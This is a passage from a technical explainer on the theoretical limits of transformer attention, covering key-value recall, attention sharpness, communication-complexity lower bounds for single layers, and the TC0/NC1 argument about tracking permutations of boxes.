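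The construction spaces the N tokens evenly around a circle. Token j's vector is the cosine and sine of the angle 2πj/N. Each key-value pair needs four coordinates, two for the key and two for the value. The query is the target key's two coordinates. Its dot product with a stored key is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if the keys match and smaller if they don't.

Hampe and colleagues use hard attention, an idealised version of the softmax that gives all the weight to the highest score and divides it equally among ties. Here two positions tie, because the target key at the end of the input also matches itself, so each gets half the weight. The final position has zeros where a value would be, so the head returns half of the right value, and the construction doubles all values to compensate. Finally, the model compares the result with the N directions around the circle and outputs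 the closest token. A wrong key always scores at least 1/N² below the right one, so on the order of log N bits of precision are enough to tell them apart.

The keys need little width, but their scores are very close. With 1,000 keys, neighbouring keys are 0.36 degrees apart, and the cosine of 0.36 degrees is about 0.99998. The right key therefore wins by 0.00002, or by 0.00001 after the scaling that Hampe and colleagues apply. Many language models use bfloat16, a 16-bit number format whose values just below 1 are 1/256 apart, or about 0.004. If a model rounded its scores to bfloat16, the right key would lead by a full step only with about 70 keys or fewer. Rounding to the nearest value would still separate the scores with up to about 100 keys.

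An ordinary softmax makes the problem worse because it has to amplify the right key's tiny lead. If all 1,000 keys are in the dictionary, it needs a sharpness of about 90,000 to give the right key 3/4 of the weight.

Keys in a wider space are much easier to separate. Take 1,000 random directions in 128 dimensions, a common width for an attention head. The cosine between two of them has a standard deviation of 1/√128, or 0.088, and the highest of about a thousand such cosines is around √(2 ln 1,000 / 128), or 0.33. This formula slightly overestimates the maximum at this size, and the right key's average lead over the next-closest key is about 0.71, more than 30,000 times the lead on the circle. A sharpness of about 8 is typically enough to give the right key 3/4 of the weight.

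So a wider head needs less precision and less sharpness. Hampe and colleagues found the same on a small scale when they gave each token a second angle, which turns 88 times as fast as the first. Tokens close together on one circle are then usually far apart on the other, and the smallest lead among 1,000 keys rose from 0.00001 to 0.0077. They also ran the constructed models with an ordinary softmax on dictionaries of 100 pairs. All the models reached 100% accuracy once the softmax was sharp enough, and those with more angles needed less sharpness.

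Training didn't find the four-dimensional solution. On dictionaries of 100 pairs from a vocabulary of 1,000, trained models of dimension 4 stayed close to chance, and even those initialised with the constructed weights averaged only 1.84% accuracy. In 8 dimensions, models initialised with the constructed weights reached 99.86%, while randomly initialised models performed poorly. With 16 or 32 dimensions, random initialisation worked just as well. These widths are small compared with 128, which suggests that real models have more than enough dimensions for the lookup itself.

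### Why softmax escapes the ceiling on linear attention

Linear attention can also give every key its own direction, but Lindqvist and Orvieto measured a fairly strict limit of about one pair per 32 numbers of state. This is because the two mechanisms turn scores into weights differently.

In linear attention the weights are the scores themselves. With random keys in d dimensions, the interference from the wrong keys adds up, as it does in matrix memories. Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory*, which they describe as closer to a blog post than a formal paper, calculated that the noise has K/d times the power of the signal. So d must be at least about as large as K for linear attention to return a clean copy of the value. Ghriss and Chakraborty (2026), in *Kernelized Linear Attention*, derived a similar ceiling of 2d pairs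 for keys spread out as evenly as possible. The matrix memories in the previous section hold more because they can tolerate a noisy copy as long as the right candidate scores highest.

The softmax applies an exponential first. If a wrong key's score is lower by g before the layer multiplies it by β, its weight is exp(−βg) times the right key's. For K competitors with the same gap, the power of the noise is K · exp(−2βg) relative to the signal, so the signal is stronger as long as

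K < exp(2βg), or equivalently β > ln K / (2g)

The sharpness a head needs thus grows only with the logarithm of the number of facts it has to separate. Haris and Onak's condition has the same logarithm but requires about twice the sharpness. They allow any wrong values, even ones that all err in the same direction, whereas Ghriss and Chakraborty assume the wrong values are random and partly cancel.

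Ordinary heads can reach this level of sharpness. Suppose the keys' coordinates have a typical size of 1 and the query equals the right key. A standard head divides the dot product by √d, so with d = 128 the right key scores √128, or about 11.3, while the scores of random wrong keys scatter around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The right key would then keep 3/4 of the weight against about 16,000 wrong keys. Under the general rule given by Zhong and colleagues, the key dimension with the usual scaling has to grow only like the square of log K, because the right key's lead in score grows like √d and has to grow as fast as log K.

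This advantage depends on keeping the cache. An exponential is an infinite sum of powers, and linear attention could reproduce each power of the dot product by adding another, larger block to its state, so an exact copy of softmax attention would need infinitely many blocks. If the scores stay within a fixed bound, however, a finite number of powers gives a good approximation. *Free Energy Mixer* proves that a softmax head with bounded scores is nearly equivalent to a linear one with a fixed-size state, and for a head with a key dimension of 1 the number of terms grows only in proportion to the bound. A softmax head that never becomes sharp therefore has a limit much like that of linear attention.

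As expected, models with softmax attention in *Chain-of-Thought and Compressed Looped Transformers* (2026) averaged at least 99.9% in every associative recall test, while models with gated linear attention needed a larger state each time the number of pairs increased. These tests were small, with loads such as 16 and 24.

Ghriss and Chakraborty trained small models on up to 64 pairs in at most 256 tokens, then tested them on up to 1,024 pairs in 4,096 tokens. A softmax model without positional information got everything right at every length. Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent design with a state of 8,192 numbers, fell from 100% at 512 tokens to 17% at 4,096. Their own design has a fixed state of about 266,000 numbers and still scored 98.5% on the longest test, where the softmax model's cache held about 1,049,000. A fixed state can therefore handle a given load if it is large enough from the start.

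The same experiments also show that a large cache isn't always enough. When Ghriss and Chakraborty added rotary position embeddings, which rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on their position, the softmax model's accuracy fell from 99.4% at 512 tokens to 1.2% at 4,096, even though the embeddings didn't shrink the cache. Queries probably no longer matched the right keys at distances the model hadn't seen in training. Leaving out position information isn't a general solution, because when a key appeared twice with different values, the model without it chose the later value only about half the time.

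### How sharp attention has to be

A trained model has fixed weights, and its sharpness doesn't automatically rise with the length of the text. Bruno, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers* that if sharpness stays constant, even a key that leads all the others by a fixed margin ends up with an attention weight of order 1/K, because the growing number of competing keys outweighs its lead. Some model designers therefore multiply the scores by a factor that grows with the length of the text. In Qwen-family models, for instance, this factor is proportional to log K beyond the training length.

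The logarithm is the right rule if the gap between the best score and the rest stays constant, but more facts usually mean closer competitors. Bruno and colleagues calculated the effect for random keys on a sphere in d dimensions, with d fixed as the text grows. At sharpness β, a key competes seriously with the best match only if it lies within a distance of about 1/√β of the query. The surface of the sphere has d − 1 dimensions, so this region contains about K · β^(−(d−1)/2) keys. Attention can single out individual keys once that number falls to about one, which requires

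β ≈ K^(2/(d−1))

This quantity is K² on a circle, where d = 2, which explains why the four-dimensional dictionary needs such enormous sharpness. With 128 dimensions the exponent is 2/127, so doubling K raises the quantity by only about 1%. At realistic lengths, the closest competitor in a wide head gets closer so slowly as K grows that the logarithm is the better guide to the sharpness needed.

Hayase and Karakida (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, found a condition that covers both cases. Let N(t) be the number of positions whose scores lie within t of the highest, including the highest itself. The critical sharpness is the largest value of ln N(t) / t over all t. If every competitor scores g below the highest, this is ln K / g. On the circle of 1,000 keys, the two nearest neighbours determine the result, which is ln 3 / 0.00002,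 or about 55,000, the same order of magnitude as the 90,000 above.

Hayase and Karakida found that neither the gap nor the best rule was constant in real models. They ran Qwen-7B-Chat on texts longer than its training window of 8,192 tokens and varied how fast the sharpness grew. Its predictions were best when the sharpness grew roughly like the square of the logarithm, or slightly faster. But when they trained a 124-million-parameter model that could learn its own sharpness at every position, the values grew more like the square root of the logarithm. They explain that the two tests average over the model's attention in different ways. The logarithmic rule therefore describes one arrangement of scores, and can't by itself predict the length at which a particular model will start to lose facts.

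### The price of matching arbitrary identifiers

So far the query and the right key have been copies of the same vector. A model may also need to link different items, for example so that "France" attends to "Paris" whenever both appear in the text. In *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention*, Adler (2025) studied how many such relations one attention layer can encode. There are m items and m' relations, each connecting one item to another. Training fixes the relations, and the layer must recognise them in any text that contains the items involved. Adler measures the layer's resources by its total key dimension D, which is the number of heads multiplied by the key width of each head.

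The lower bound comes from counting. There are m(m − 1) ordered pairs of different items, and the number of ways to choose m' of them has a logarithm of order m' · log(m²/m') when the relations are sparse. The matrices that produce queries and keys have 2dD entries in total, where d is the width of the residual stream. If each entry supplies a constant number of useful bits, a layer that can encode every possible set of m' relations needs D of at least the order of

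(m'/d) · log(m²/m')

Adler also proved the bound without counting bits, assuming that true relations outscore false ones by a fixed margin and that the weights are bounded. If each item has exactly one partner, the formula becomes (m/d) · log m. Adler trained simplified attention layers on such tasks with 64 to 512 items, and the smallest key dimension that worked was about 1.19 times this value.

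The total key width a layer needs depends heavily on how it is divided among heads. When there are more items than dimensions, their vectors must overlap, so a query meant for one item also picks up traces of others. In Adler's construction, this noise is proportional to the number of targets a head handles. A single head handling all m targets needs a key width of order (m/d)² · log m. If m/d heads handle d targets each, every head needs only order log m, for a total of (m/d) · log m. Dividing the targets this way reduces the total key width by a factor of m/d, which is 8 for 512 items in 64 dimensions. Adler compared only designs of this type, so a different single-head design might do better. With an ordinary softmax, each head also needs a minimum width of order (log L)² for a text with L items, for the same reason that Zhong and colleagues found.

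The weights encode these relations, and a text adds no new ones. The bound limits which identifiers a layer can match with each other, not how many facts a context can hold.

One of Adler's experiments contains both kinds of link. A one-layer transformer used GPT-2's vectors for 6,144 tokens and had to learn a fixed partner for each token during training. Each prompt contained 16 new pairs and one query token. The model had to find the query's learned partner among the pairs and output the token that the prompt paired with that partner. With several heads and a total key dimension of 512, the model was almost always right. With a single head and a key dimension of 256 or more, accuracy collapsed to almost 0% in some training runs and levelled off at about 81% in the others. Every prompt contained 16 bindings, so the failures weren't due to a larger load.

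The bound is also consistent with the efficient lookup in Bhattamishra and colleagues' proof, because the bound applies to a layer that must be able to learn any set of relations, including completely irregular ones. To look up a binding, a layer only needs the rule that equal identifiers match, which it can implement by using the same projection for queries and keys. A text with ten times as many bindings needs ten times as many cache entries but no new rule, as long as the model can still produce identifiers far enough apart for its heads to distinguish.

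## The case that one attention layer passes on too little

The lookup constructions in the previous section require each key to share a position with its value, and the question to be at the position where the model answers. Ordinary text has neither property. In "Ann has the lamp", the name and the object are at different positions, and after "Bob has the" the model must answer at "the", not at "Bob". A single attention layer can handle such text only if its heads can carry roughly the whole list of bindings to the answering position, and the number of bits this takes grows with the list.

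### Counting the bits that people exchange

The proofs come from communication complexity, a branch of computer science concerned with how many bits people must exchange to solve a problem when each has only part of the input. The people can compute for as long as they like and agree on any code beforehand. Only the exchanged bits count, so a lower bound applies to every possible method. The earlier argument about the fixed state of recurrent networks was of the same kind.

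Suppose Faye has a list with the profession of each of K people, chosen from K possible professions, and Xavier has to find out one person's profession. If Xavier can speak first, he sends the person's name, which takes log2 K bits, and Faye replies with the profession, which takes another log2 K bits. For K = 1,000, they exchange only about 20 bits.

If only Faye can speak, and she doesn't know whom Xavier wants to know about, she has to send many more bits. Xavier must be able to look up any of the K people from her message alone, so the earlier counting argument for a store of bindings also applies to the message. It must contain K log2 K bits, or about 9,970 for K = 1,000, which is enough to describe the entire list.

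### From a message to an attention layer

*On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou, 2024) uses this argument to show that one attention layer can't reliably compose two functions. In the paper's example, a prompt lists people's mothers ("the mother of John is Helen"), then professions ("Helen is a doctor"), and finally asks for the profession of John's mother. The layer must give the answer at the position of "John". In general, the prompt describes two functions g and f on K elements, and the layer must compute f(g(x)).

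The argument divides the prompt among three people. Faye has the sentences about professions, Grace has the sentences about mothers, and Xavier has the question. All three know the layer's weights and that the question is about John. Grace may send Xavier as much as she likes, so he can learn that John's mother is Helen. But Faye can't talk to Grace, so Faye doesn't know whose profession Xavier will need, and her message must be at least K log2 K bits long.

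Now suppose that some attention layer always answers correctly. The three could then use it as follows.

1. In the first layer, the query vector at "John" depends only on that token and its position. Faye can therefore compute it herself.

2. The output of a head at "John" is a fraction, Σ exp(q · k_j) v_j divided by Σ exp(q · k_j), where both sums run over all positions j. Each term depends on a single token, so each sum splits into the contributions of Faye's, Grace's and Xavier's tokens:

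   output = (F + G + X) / (F′ + G′ + X′)

3. If the value vectors have d coordinates, F is a vector of d numbers and F′ is one number. Faye sends both for each of the H heads, which takes H(d + 1)p bits at p bits per number.

4. Grace sends G and G′. Xavier adds everything up, divides, applies the rest of the layer and reads off the answer.

If H(d + 1)p is less than K log2 K, Xavier has obtained the answer from a message that was too short, which is impossible. So no such layer exists, whatever its weights and however large the feedforward network that processes the heads' outputs. Each head reduces the sentences about professions to d + 1 numbers, no matter how many there are.

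### How large K has to be

The threshold depends heavily on what d means. In the theorem's statement, d is the embedding dimension, which would be 4,096 in a model of width 4,096. For a layer of that model with 32 heads and 16-bit numbers, Faye's message would have about 2.1 million bits, and the bound would first exclude the layer at about K = 124,000.

However, the same paper defines D as the embedding dimension and d as the length of a head's output. The proof supports using the smaller d, because it counts one number for each coordinate of the value vectors. With 32 heads in a model of this width, value vectors usually have 128 coordinates, so the message has 66,048 bits and the threshold falls to about K = 5,300.

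Even this figure may be too low, because Peng and colleagues assume that p bits are enough for each part of F and F′. *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* treats the rounding more carefully. It has the sender transmit F/F′ and the logarithm of F′, with every number rounded to 3p bits, and proves that the receiver can then compute the head's output to p bits. This makes the message three times as long, which raises the threshold from about 5,300 to about 14,300.

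A layer above the threshold doesn't get everything wrong. If the message is R bits too short, so that R = K log2 K − H(d + 1)p, Peng and colleagues prove that the probability of a wrong answer, averaged over all functions and questions, is at least

R / (3K log2 K)

Faye's message has K log2 K − R bits, so on average it can provide at most log2 K − R/K bits about each entry on her list. When g is random, Xavier is equally likely to need any of the entries, so on average he is at least R/K bits short of the log2 K bits he needs. Fano's inequality converts this shortage into a lower bound on his probability of error.

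For the layer with 128-coordinate values, the formula gives a minimum error rate of 17% at K = 10,000 and 32% at K = 100,000. This bound can never exceed a third. The true minimum for an unrestricted message can't be much higher than the bound, because Faye could send as many complete entries as fit and omit the rest. Xavier would be wrong only about the omitted entries, which make up about half the list at K = 10,000.

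An attention layer will probably do worse than that, because the lemma allows Faye any code, while the layer can only add up value vectors with exponential weights. Peng and colleagues describe this as a very poor way to encode a list. The bound gives a size at which failure is certain, but real layers may fail at much smaller sizes.

### Where the question stands

The function g matters little to this proof, which does not count Grace's messages. Peng and colleagues point out that the argument also covers a single lookup, such as a list of birthplaces followed by "where was Einstein born?", provided that the answer must appear at the last token. If that token is the question mark, its query vector in the first layer is the same whoever the question is about, so the heads must give each birthplace a weight that does not depend on the person named.

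This seems to contradict the one-layer index lookup of Bhattamishra and colleagues, which needs a width of only order log K. Dooley, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *VC Dimension and Expressivity of Real-Valued Transformers*, explain the difference. They prove that one layer can return the k-th bit of a list if the number k stands at the position where the model gives its answer. In their construction, position j gets the score

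4γkj − 2γj² = 2γk² − 2γ(j − k)²

where γ sets the sharpness. The score is highest at j = k, but the term with kj requires the query vector to contain k. If the model instead gives its answer at a blank token after k, the query can't contain it, and the impossibility proofs apply.

The same thing happens if the question comes before the list. *Indexing* (Kozachinskiy, Opazo and Urrutia, 2026) considers an input that starts with the index and ends with a separate token for the answer. No single layer of softmax or linear attention can solve this task if its size grows more slowly than every fixed power of the list's length, but two layers of constant size can. A single recurrent layer of constant size can also solve it, presumably because it can store the index and wait for the right bit. This reverses the usual ranking, in which recurrent networks need more room for a lookup.

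### When keys and values are apart

Putting the question in the right place isn't enough if keys and values are at different positions. Hampe and colleagues studied dictionaries in this format, for example "Ann lamp Bob map Cara coin", followed by the target key "Bob". The vocabulary has N tokens, and the dictionary can contain up to N pairs. They proved that a one-layer transformer can answer every such query only if

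heads × width × precision ≥ (1/3) N log2 N

In the proof, one person has the values in order and the other has the keys in order. Both know the target key, but only the second person knows its position in the list. The first person can't tell which of the N values is the answer, so she has to send all of them, which takes N log2 N bits. If a transformer layer could solve the task, she would need to send at most three times as many bits as the product on the left, because each number needs up to 3p bits.

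In the first layer, the attention score for "lamp" depends only on the query, the word "lamp" and its position, so it is the same whether the word before it is "Ann" or "Bob". A head can give more weight to lamps, or to the second object on the list, but not to whichever object comes after "Bob". The key vectors at "Ann" and "Bob" don't change this, because attention adds each position's contribution separately.

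One layer can still solve the task if it is wide enough. Hampe and colleagues constructed a one-layer transformer with a single head and a width of 2N + 2 (2,002 for N = 1,000), in which every position has its own coordinate. The head weights each token in proportion to its number in the vocabulary, so its output is a scaled copy of the entire input. A large feedforward network then finds the answer in this copy. With numbers of order log N bits, the product of heads, width and precision is of order N log N, which matches the lower bound, so that bound can't be improved by more than a constant factor. A single layer can therefore answer every query only by passing on nearly all of the input.

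*One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* proves a similar bound for the task of finding the last earlier occurrence of the current token and repeating the token that came after it, which is common in language modelling. For a text of n tokens, the product of the number of heads, the width and the precision must be at least of order n, even if the alphabet has only three symbols. With two layers, a product of order log n is enough.

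### What a second layer changes

The two-layer solution copies each key to the position of its value before the lookup begins. Hampe and colleagues showed that this takes one head per layer, precision of order log N, and a width of 7 regardless of vocabulary size. Two of the seven coordinates encode the token as a point on a circle, and two more encode the number of its pair, which "Bob" and "map" share. One coordinate marks whether the position holds a key or a value, and the remaining two start out empty.

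In the first layer, the position of "map" attends equally to the two positions with its pair number, "Bob" and "map" itself. The head writes the average of their codes into the empty coordinates. The feedforward network doubles this average and subtracts the code for "map", which leaves the code for "Bob". The position now contains both the object and its owner.

The second layer can then do the lookup as if each pair had shared a position from the start. The final "Bob" forms a query that matches the copied "Bob" at "map", and the head returns the code for "map". The marker lowers the scores of the key positions, including the final "Bob", which would otherwise match its own query as well as "map" does.

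A sentence like "Bob has the" needs one more copy, from "Bob" to "the". The first layer can make this copy at the same time as the others, because the copies don't depend on each other. Two layers are therefore enough for static recall even when neither the keys nor the question is where a single layer would need it. *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* also notes that interpretability researchers have found heads that perform this kind of lookup throughout trained language models.

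In communication terms, the second layer lets Xavier speak first. After one layer, the vector at "John" can contain the fact that his mother is Helen, so the next query can be for Helen's profession. The one-layer proof then fails at its first step, because Faye can no longer compute that query from her own sentences. Two layers can deliver only about twice as many bits as one, but the second layer can select the bits that the answer needs. Peng and colleagues mention a similar classic result, that people who take turns following a chain of references through each other's lists must exchange exponentially more bits if they have one turn too few.

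They also acknowledge that their result no longer holds for models with several layers, although they suspect that deeper models have a similar weakness. They cite examples of language models failing to compose functions on small domains as evidence, but the theorem can't explain those failures because language models have many layers. Kozachinskiy, Urrutia and colleagues (2025) state in *Strassen Attention, Split VC Dimension and Compositionality in Transformers* that two layers are enough to compose two functions.

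### What trained models do with one layer

Hampe and colleagues also trained one-layer models with a single head and widths from 4 to 32. With keys and values at consecutive positions, 10 pairs and a vocabulary of 20, average accuracy rose with width from 13.6% to 21.7%. With 100 pairs and a vocabulary of 1,000, it was about 0.5% at every width. When each key shared a position with its value, models with widths of 16 and 32 had reached more than 99% on dictionaries of this larger size.

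The best models probably rose to 21.7% without learning which value belonged to which key. With 10 random values from a vocabulary of 20, a model that ignored the keys and always named the most common value in the dictionary would be right about 21.8% of the time. On the larger dictionaries, the best models scored below the roughly 1.1% they would have got by naming a random value from the dictionary.

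The lower bound explains only some of these failures. The values of 100 pairs from a vocabulary of 1,000 amount to about 1,000 bits. If the models used ordinary 32-bit numbers, the bound rules out widths of 4 and 8 but not 16 or 32, and it rules out none of the models on the small dictionaries. The feedforward networks may have been too small. They had no more hidden units than the model's width, but the known one-layer solution needs a large network to decode the copied input. Training may also have missed solutions that exist.

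Hampe and colleagues didn't train two-layer models for comparison. *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* cites earlier experiments in which one-layer models were difficult to train on that task and two-layer models learned it. Those results agree with the theory, but Hampe and colleagues used a different task.

### If numbers have unlimited precision

The communication argument requires a limit on p. If numbers could have infinitely many digits, Faye could encode her entire list in one number, and counting bits would prove nothing.

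Kozachinskiy (2024), in *Lower bounds on transformers with infinite precision*, proved that unlimited precision doesn't help a small layer with function composition. He instead limits the size of the feedforward network that computes the answer from the attention output. Some limit of this kind is necessary for the proof, because an infinitely precise layer can pass on the whole input, and a large enough network can compute any function of it.

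In his version of the task, the input is a list φ(1), …, φ(n), and the model must decide whether φ(φ(1)) = 1. He lets the first entry be any number from 2 to n and restricts all the other entries to 1 or 2. The first entry then points to one of the others, and the answer is yes if that entry is 1. Different choices of the other entries give every possible pattern of yes and no answers across the n − 1 values of the first entry.

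As in the earlier proof, the rest of the list affects the head's output only through d + 1 numbers. If the layer solves the task, a formula with d + 1 adjustable numbers can produce all 2^(n−1) patterns. The VC dimension of a family of formulas is the largest number of inputs on which it can produce every pattern. A theorem bounds the VC dimension by a polynomial in the number of adjustable numbers and arithmetic operations, even if the numbers are infinitely precise. So the width or the size of the feedforward network must grow at least as fast as some fixed power of n.

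Kozachinskiy and colleagues extended the result to layers with several heads and to other tasks. They proved that at least one of the number of heads, the width and the size of the feedforward network must be large. Both papers' bounds show that greater precision can't remove the limit. Neither paper specifies the power of n, so the bounds don't give a threshold like 5,300 for a particular layer.

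Precision does help with some other tasks, such as recognising palindromes. A layer can compute a single number whose successive digits record the differences between the first and last symbols, the second and second-to-last, and so on. This number is zero only for palindromes. With unlimited precision, Kozachinskiy's construction needs only a constant width and a constant-size network for this test, whereas with few bits the width would have to grow as a power of the input length. Unlike a lookup, which must be able to answer many different questions, a palindrome test needs only one yes-or-no answer about the whole input.

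Deeper models at infinite precision also have limits, but these are far too loose to exclude static recall. Dooley and colleagues proved that for an input of length n, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can read out digits of a number much beyond the n⁴-th binary place. Their method measures how many patterns a task requires when part of the input is held fixed, as in the pointer example. On this measure, the upper limit for a trained transformer is of order n⁶, while any task with a fixed vocabulary needs at most a constant times n.

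### How much of the limit survives

The case is strong for one layer. The bound of Peng and colleagues holds for every choice of weights and for random as well as worst-case inputs, and later proofs show that higher precision does not avoid it. But the bound is a poor explanation for what language models do. Ravulapalli and Chadha found that recall in open models declined at between 3 and 24 bindings, while the communication bound does not limit a single layer of ordinary size until there are thousands. Those models also have many layers, and for static recall a second layer reduces the required size from order N log N to order log N.

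The limit may return when an answer depends on many bindings at once. Kozachinskiy and colleagues consider a table showing which researchers have written papers together, and ask whether each pair of researchers shares a co-author. For each pair, the model has to check all the other researchers rather than retrieve one fact. They prove that a small single layer can't do this. They also say that there is no apparent solution with any constant number of layers, but they don't prove that none exists.

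They also tried replacing ordinary attention, which scores pairs of tokens, with their Strassen attention, which scores triples and so can compare a question with two linked facts in the same step. With this change, a single layer of constant size can compose functions and find common co-authors. In training, one-layer models with Strassen attention clearly outperformed those with standard attention on both tasks. However, for a text of n tokens, the fastest known method for computing Strassen attention takes on the order of n^2.37 steps, compared with n² for ordinary attention.

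## The case that depth sets the limit when bindings change

Two layers are enough to look up a binding that never changes, even when the name, the object and the question are all at different positions. Bindings that get swapped are harder to track, because the effect of each swap depends on the swaps before it. If a model needs one layer for each swap, a long enough text will contain more swaps than the model has layers.

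### Five boxes and a list of swaps

Suppose that five boxes contain a lamp, a map, a coin, a ring and a watch, and that a text then reports four swaps.

| | Box 1 | Box 2 | Box 3 | Box 4 | Box 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | lamp | map | coin | ring | watch |
| Swap 1 and 3 | coin | map | lamp | ring | watch |
| Swap 3 and 5 | coin | map | watch | ring | lamp |
| Swap 2 and 4 | coin | ring | watch | map | lamp |
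| Swap 1 and 5 | lamp | ring | watch | map | coin |

The load is 5 throughout, and T is 4. A reader can work backwards to find what is in box 5 at the end. Box 5 got its object from box 1 in the last swap, and box 1 got that object from box 3 in the first swap, so box 5 holds the coin. The reader can't know that the first swap matters without looking at the last one.

Each swap is a permutation, a rule that specifies where the contents of each box go. Carrying out one permutation after another is called multiplying them, and the product is also a permutation. In the example, the product of the four swaps leaves box 1 alone and exchanges box 2 with box 4 and box 3 with box 5, so two swaps would have the same effect. The order matters, because the first two swaps put the lamp in box 5 but would put it in box 3 if they were reversed.

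The 120 permutations of five boxes form the group S5, and multiplying a list of its elements is called the word problem of S5. As *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) points out, every permutation is a product of swaps. For five boxes, four swaps are always enough. A model that can follow every list of swaps can therefore solve the whole word problem.

### A transformer as a shallow circuit

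Multiplying the permutations one by one takes T steps. Circuit complexity can help determine whether fewer steps would be enough. It studies the size and depth of the circuit a calculation needs. Size is the number of gates, and depth is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to the output.

TC0 is the class of problems that circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size can solve if each gate can read any number of bits and test whether at least k of them are 1. NC1 is the class of problems that circuits can solve if each gate reads only two bits but the depth can grow with the logarithm of the input length. Every problem in TC0 is also in NC1. Most researchers believe that NC1 is larger, but nobody has proved it.

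In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC0 if its numbers have on the order of log n bits for a text of n tokens. The basic reason is that a fixed-depth circuit can compute each part of a layer.

Most parts of a layer work on a fixed number of short numbers, and a circuit can replace any such calculation with a table. If the text has n = 32,768 tokens, each number might have 15 bits, so a table for a function of two numbers has 2^30 = n² rows. A circuit can check all the rows at the same time. A table for a function of a vector with 4,096 coordinates has n^4096 rows. No one could build it, but its size is still polynomial in n because the exponent doesn't depend on n.

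The softmax sums are different because they run over all n positions. Gates that count their inputs can add n such numbers in a fixed depth, which is why the result is TC0 and not a smaller class. Stacking a fixed number of layers then gives another circuit of fixed depth. Merrill and Sabharwal also showed that a single program with very little memory can write out the circuits for all input lengths. The simulation covers only one pass through the model, so it doesn't apply to a model that generates intermediate results and takes them as input for later passes.

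### Barrington's theorem

David Barrington proved in 1986 that the word problem of S5 is complete for NC1. This means the problem is in NC1, and a very shallow circuit can rewrite any other problem in NC1 as a list of permutations of five objects. If TC0 circuits could multiply those permutations, they could solve every problem in NC1, and the two classes would be equal.

The proof builds logical operations out of moves. Let X be a rotation of the first three boxes, which moves the contents of box 1 to box 2, box 2 to box 3, and box 3 to box 1. Let Y rotate boxes 3, 4 and 5 in the same way. Now carry out four moves:

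X, Y, undo X, undo Y

The result is a new rotation that moves the contents of box 2 to box 3, those of box 3 to box 5, and those of box 5 to box 2. But if X and its reversal are left out, Y and its reversal cancel and nothing moves. The same is true if Y and its reversal are left out. So if X happens only when statement A is true, and Y only when statement B is true, the four moves have an effect exactly when both statements are true.

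The outcome is again a rotation of three boxes, so after the boxes are renamed it can replace X or Y in a larger combination. Adding the reverse rotation at the end expresses "not A", because the list then moves something only when A is false. These two operations can express any logical circuit. Each level of the circuit makes the list about four times as long, so a circuit of depth D becomes a list of about 4^D moves. For an NC1 circuit, D is c · log2 n for some constant c, so the list has about n^(2c) moves, which is polynomial. Checking whether one particular object has moved at the end gives the answer to the original problem.

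Together with Merrill and Sabharwal's result, this means that if TC0 and NC1 differ, no transformer of fixed depth and logarithmic precision can follow the swaps in texts of every length. Researchers sometimes leave out the condition that the two classes differ. For example, Mishra, Tan and colleagues (2026) write in *M²RNN* that such tasks "lie strictly outside the expressivity class" of transformers.

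The condition would be hard to remove. *Olmo Hybrid*, by Merrill and colleagues, cites a theorem that transformers with an idealised form of attention can solve exactly the problems in TC0 if their input ends with enough blank tokens. The blank tokens add positions to compute with but no information. A proof that such a transformer can't track five boxes would therefore solve a major open problem by showing that TC0 and NC1 differ.

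### From permutations to people who trade coins

*The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) connected this result to tracking entities in a text. In its example, five people each have a coin, and all the coins are dimes except Carl's. Then Alice and Carl trade coins.

The reduction turns any list of permutations into such a story. Each permutation has its own fixed set of at most four sentences about trades, so the translation is easy. The story ends with the question of who has the odd coin. A model that always answered correctly could determine where a chosen object ends up after any list of permutations, which is already as hard as the whole word problem.

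The paper only sketches this reduction for people and coins, but it proves the corresponding result for chess in full. The construction places a black rook on a8 and four black queens on the squares next to it. Twelve moves swap two of these five pieces, while White moves a piece back and forth between a1 and b1. The rook ends on a8 exactly when the permutations return the first object to its place.

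The chess proof depends on notation that gives only each move's starting and target squares. Standard notation also names the type of piece, which may make the board easier to track. Similarly, in a story, a sentence such as "Put the watch into Box 1" names the object, so the latest such sentence is enough to locate the watch, but "Alice and Carl trade coins" doesn't specify which coins change hands. Merrill and colleagues note that an existing benchmark for entity tracking isn't NC1-complete in its original format, although their own variant is.

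### A limit on updates

The proof requires at most five bindings. The objects can be arranged in 120 ways, so recording the current arrangement takes log2 120, or about 6.9 bits. If only the odd coin's position matters, there are five possibilities and 2.3 bits are enough. Kuratov and colleagues recovered far more information than that from a single vector. The argument therefore limits T, the number of updates, and does not limit how many unchanged facts a model can hold.

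Extra width doesn't remove the limit either. In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) proved that a transformer with fixed depth and logarithmic precision still fails on long enough lists even if its width grows as any fixed power of T, again assuming that TC0 and NC1 differ.

However, the required depth grows slowly, because a model can combine neighbouring swaps before it knows what the boxes contain. In the example, the position of the second swap can compute the joint effect of the first two swaps, while the position of the fourth computes the joint effect of the last two. In the next round, the fourth position combines both results. Each round doubles the number of swaps a position can combine, so 1,000 swaps take 10 rounds. Liu and colleagues proved that a transformer can track any system with finitely many states in this way, with a depth of order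 log T and an embedding dimension proportional to the number of states.

A wider model could use fewer rounds, but a brute-force lookup table grows quickly. A table for combining two permutations of five boxes has 120², or 14,400, entries. If each round combined ten permutations, three rounds would be enough for 1,000 swaps, but the table would need 120^10 entries, or about 6 × 10^20. The open question about TC0 and NC1 is whether some cleverer method could work with a fixed number of rounds and polynomial size.

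*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2013 result to show that the worst-case limit is not confined to a few unusual lists of swaps. The result concerns A5, the group of the 60 permutations of five items that an even number of swaps can produce. If TC0 and NC1 differ, then on long enough random lists from A5, a circuit of fixed depth and polynomial size does no better than guessing, which is right one time in 60. How long the lists have to be depends on the circuit. The assumption is necessary because if TC0 and NC1 were equal, a circuit of fixed depth could solve the problem perfectly.

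### Why four boxes are easier

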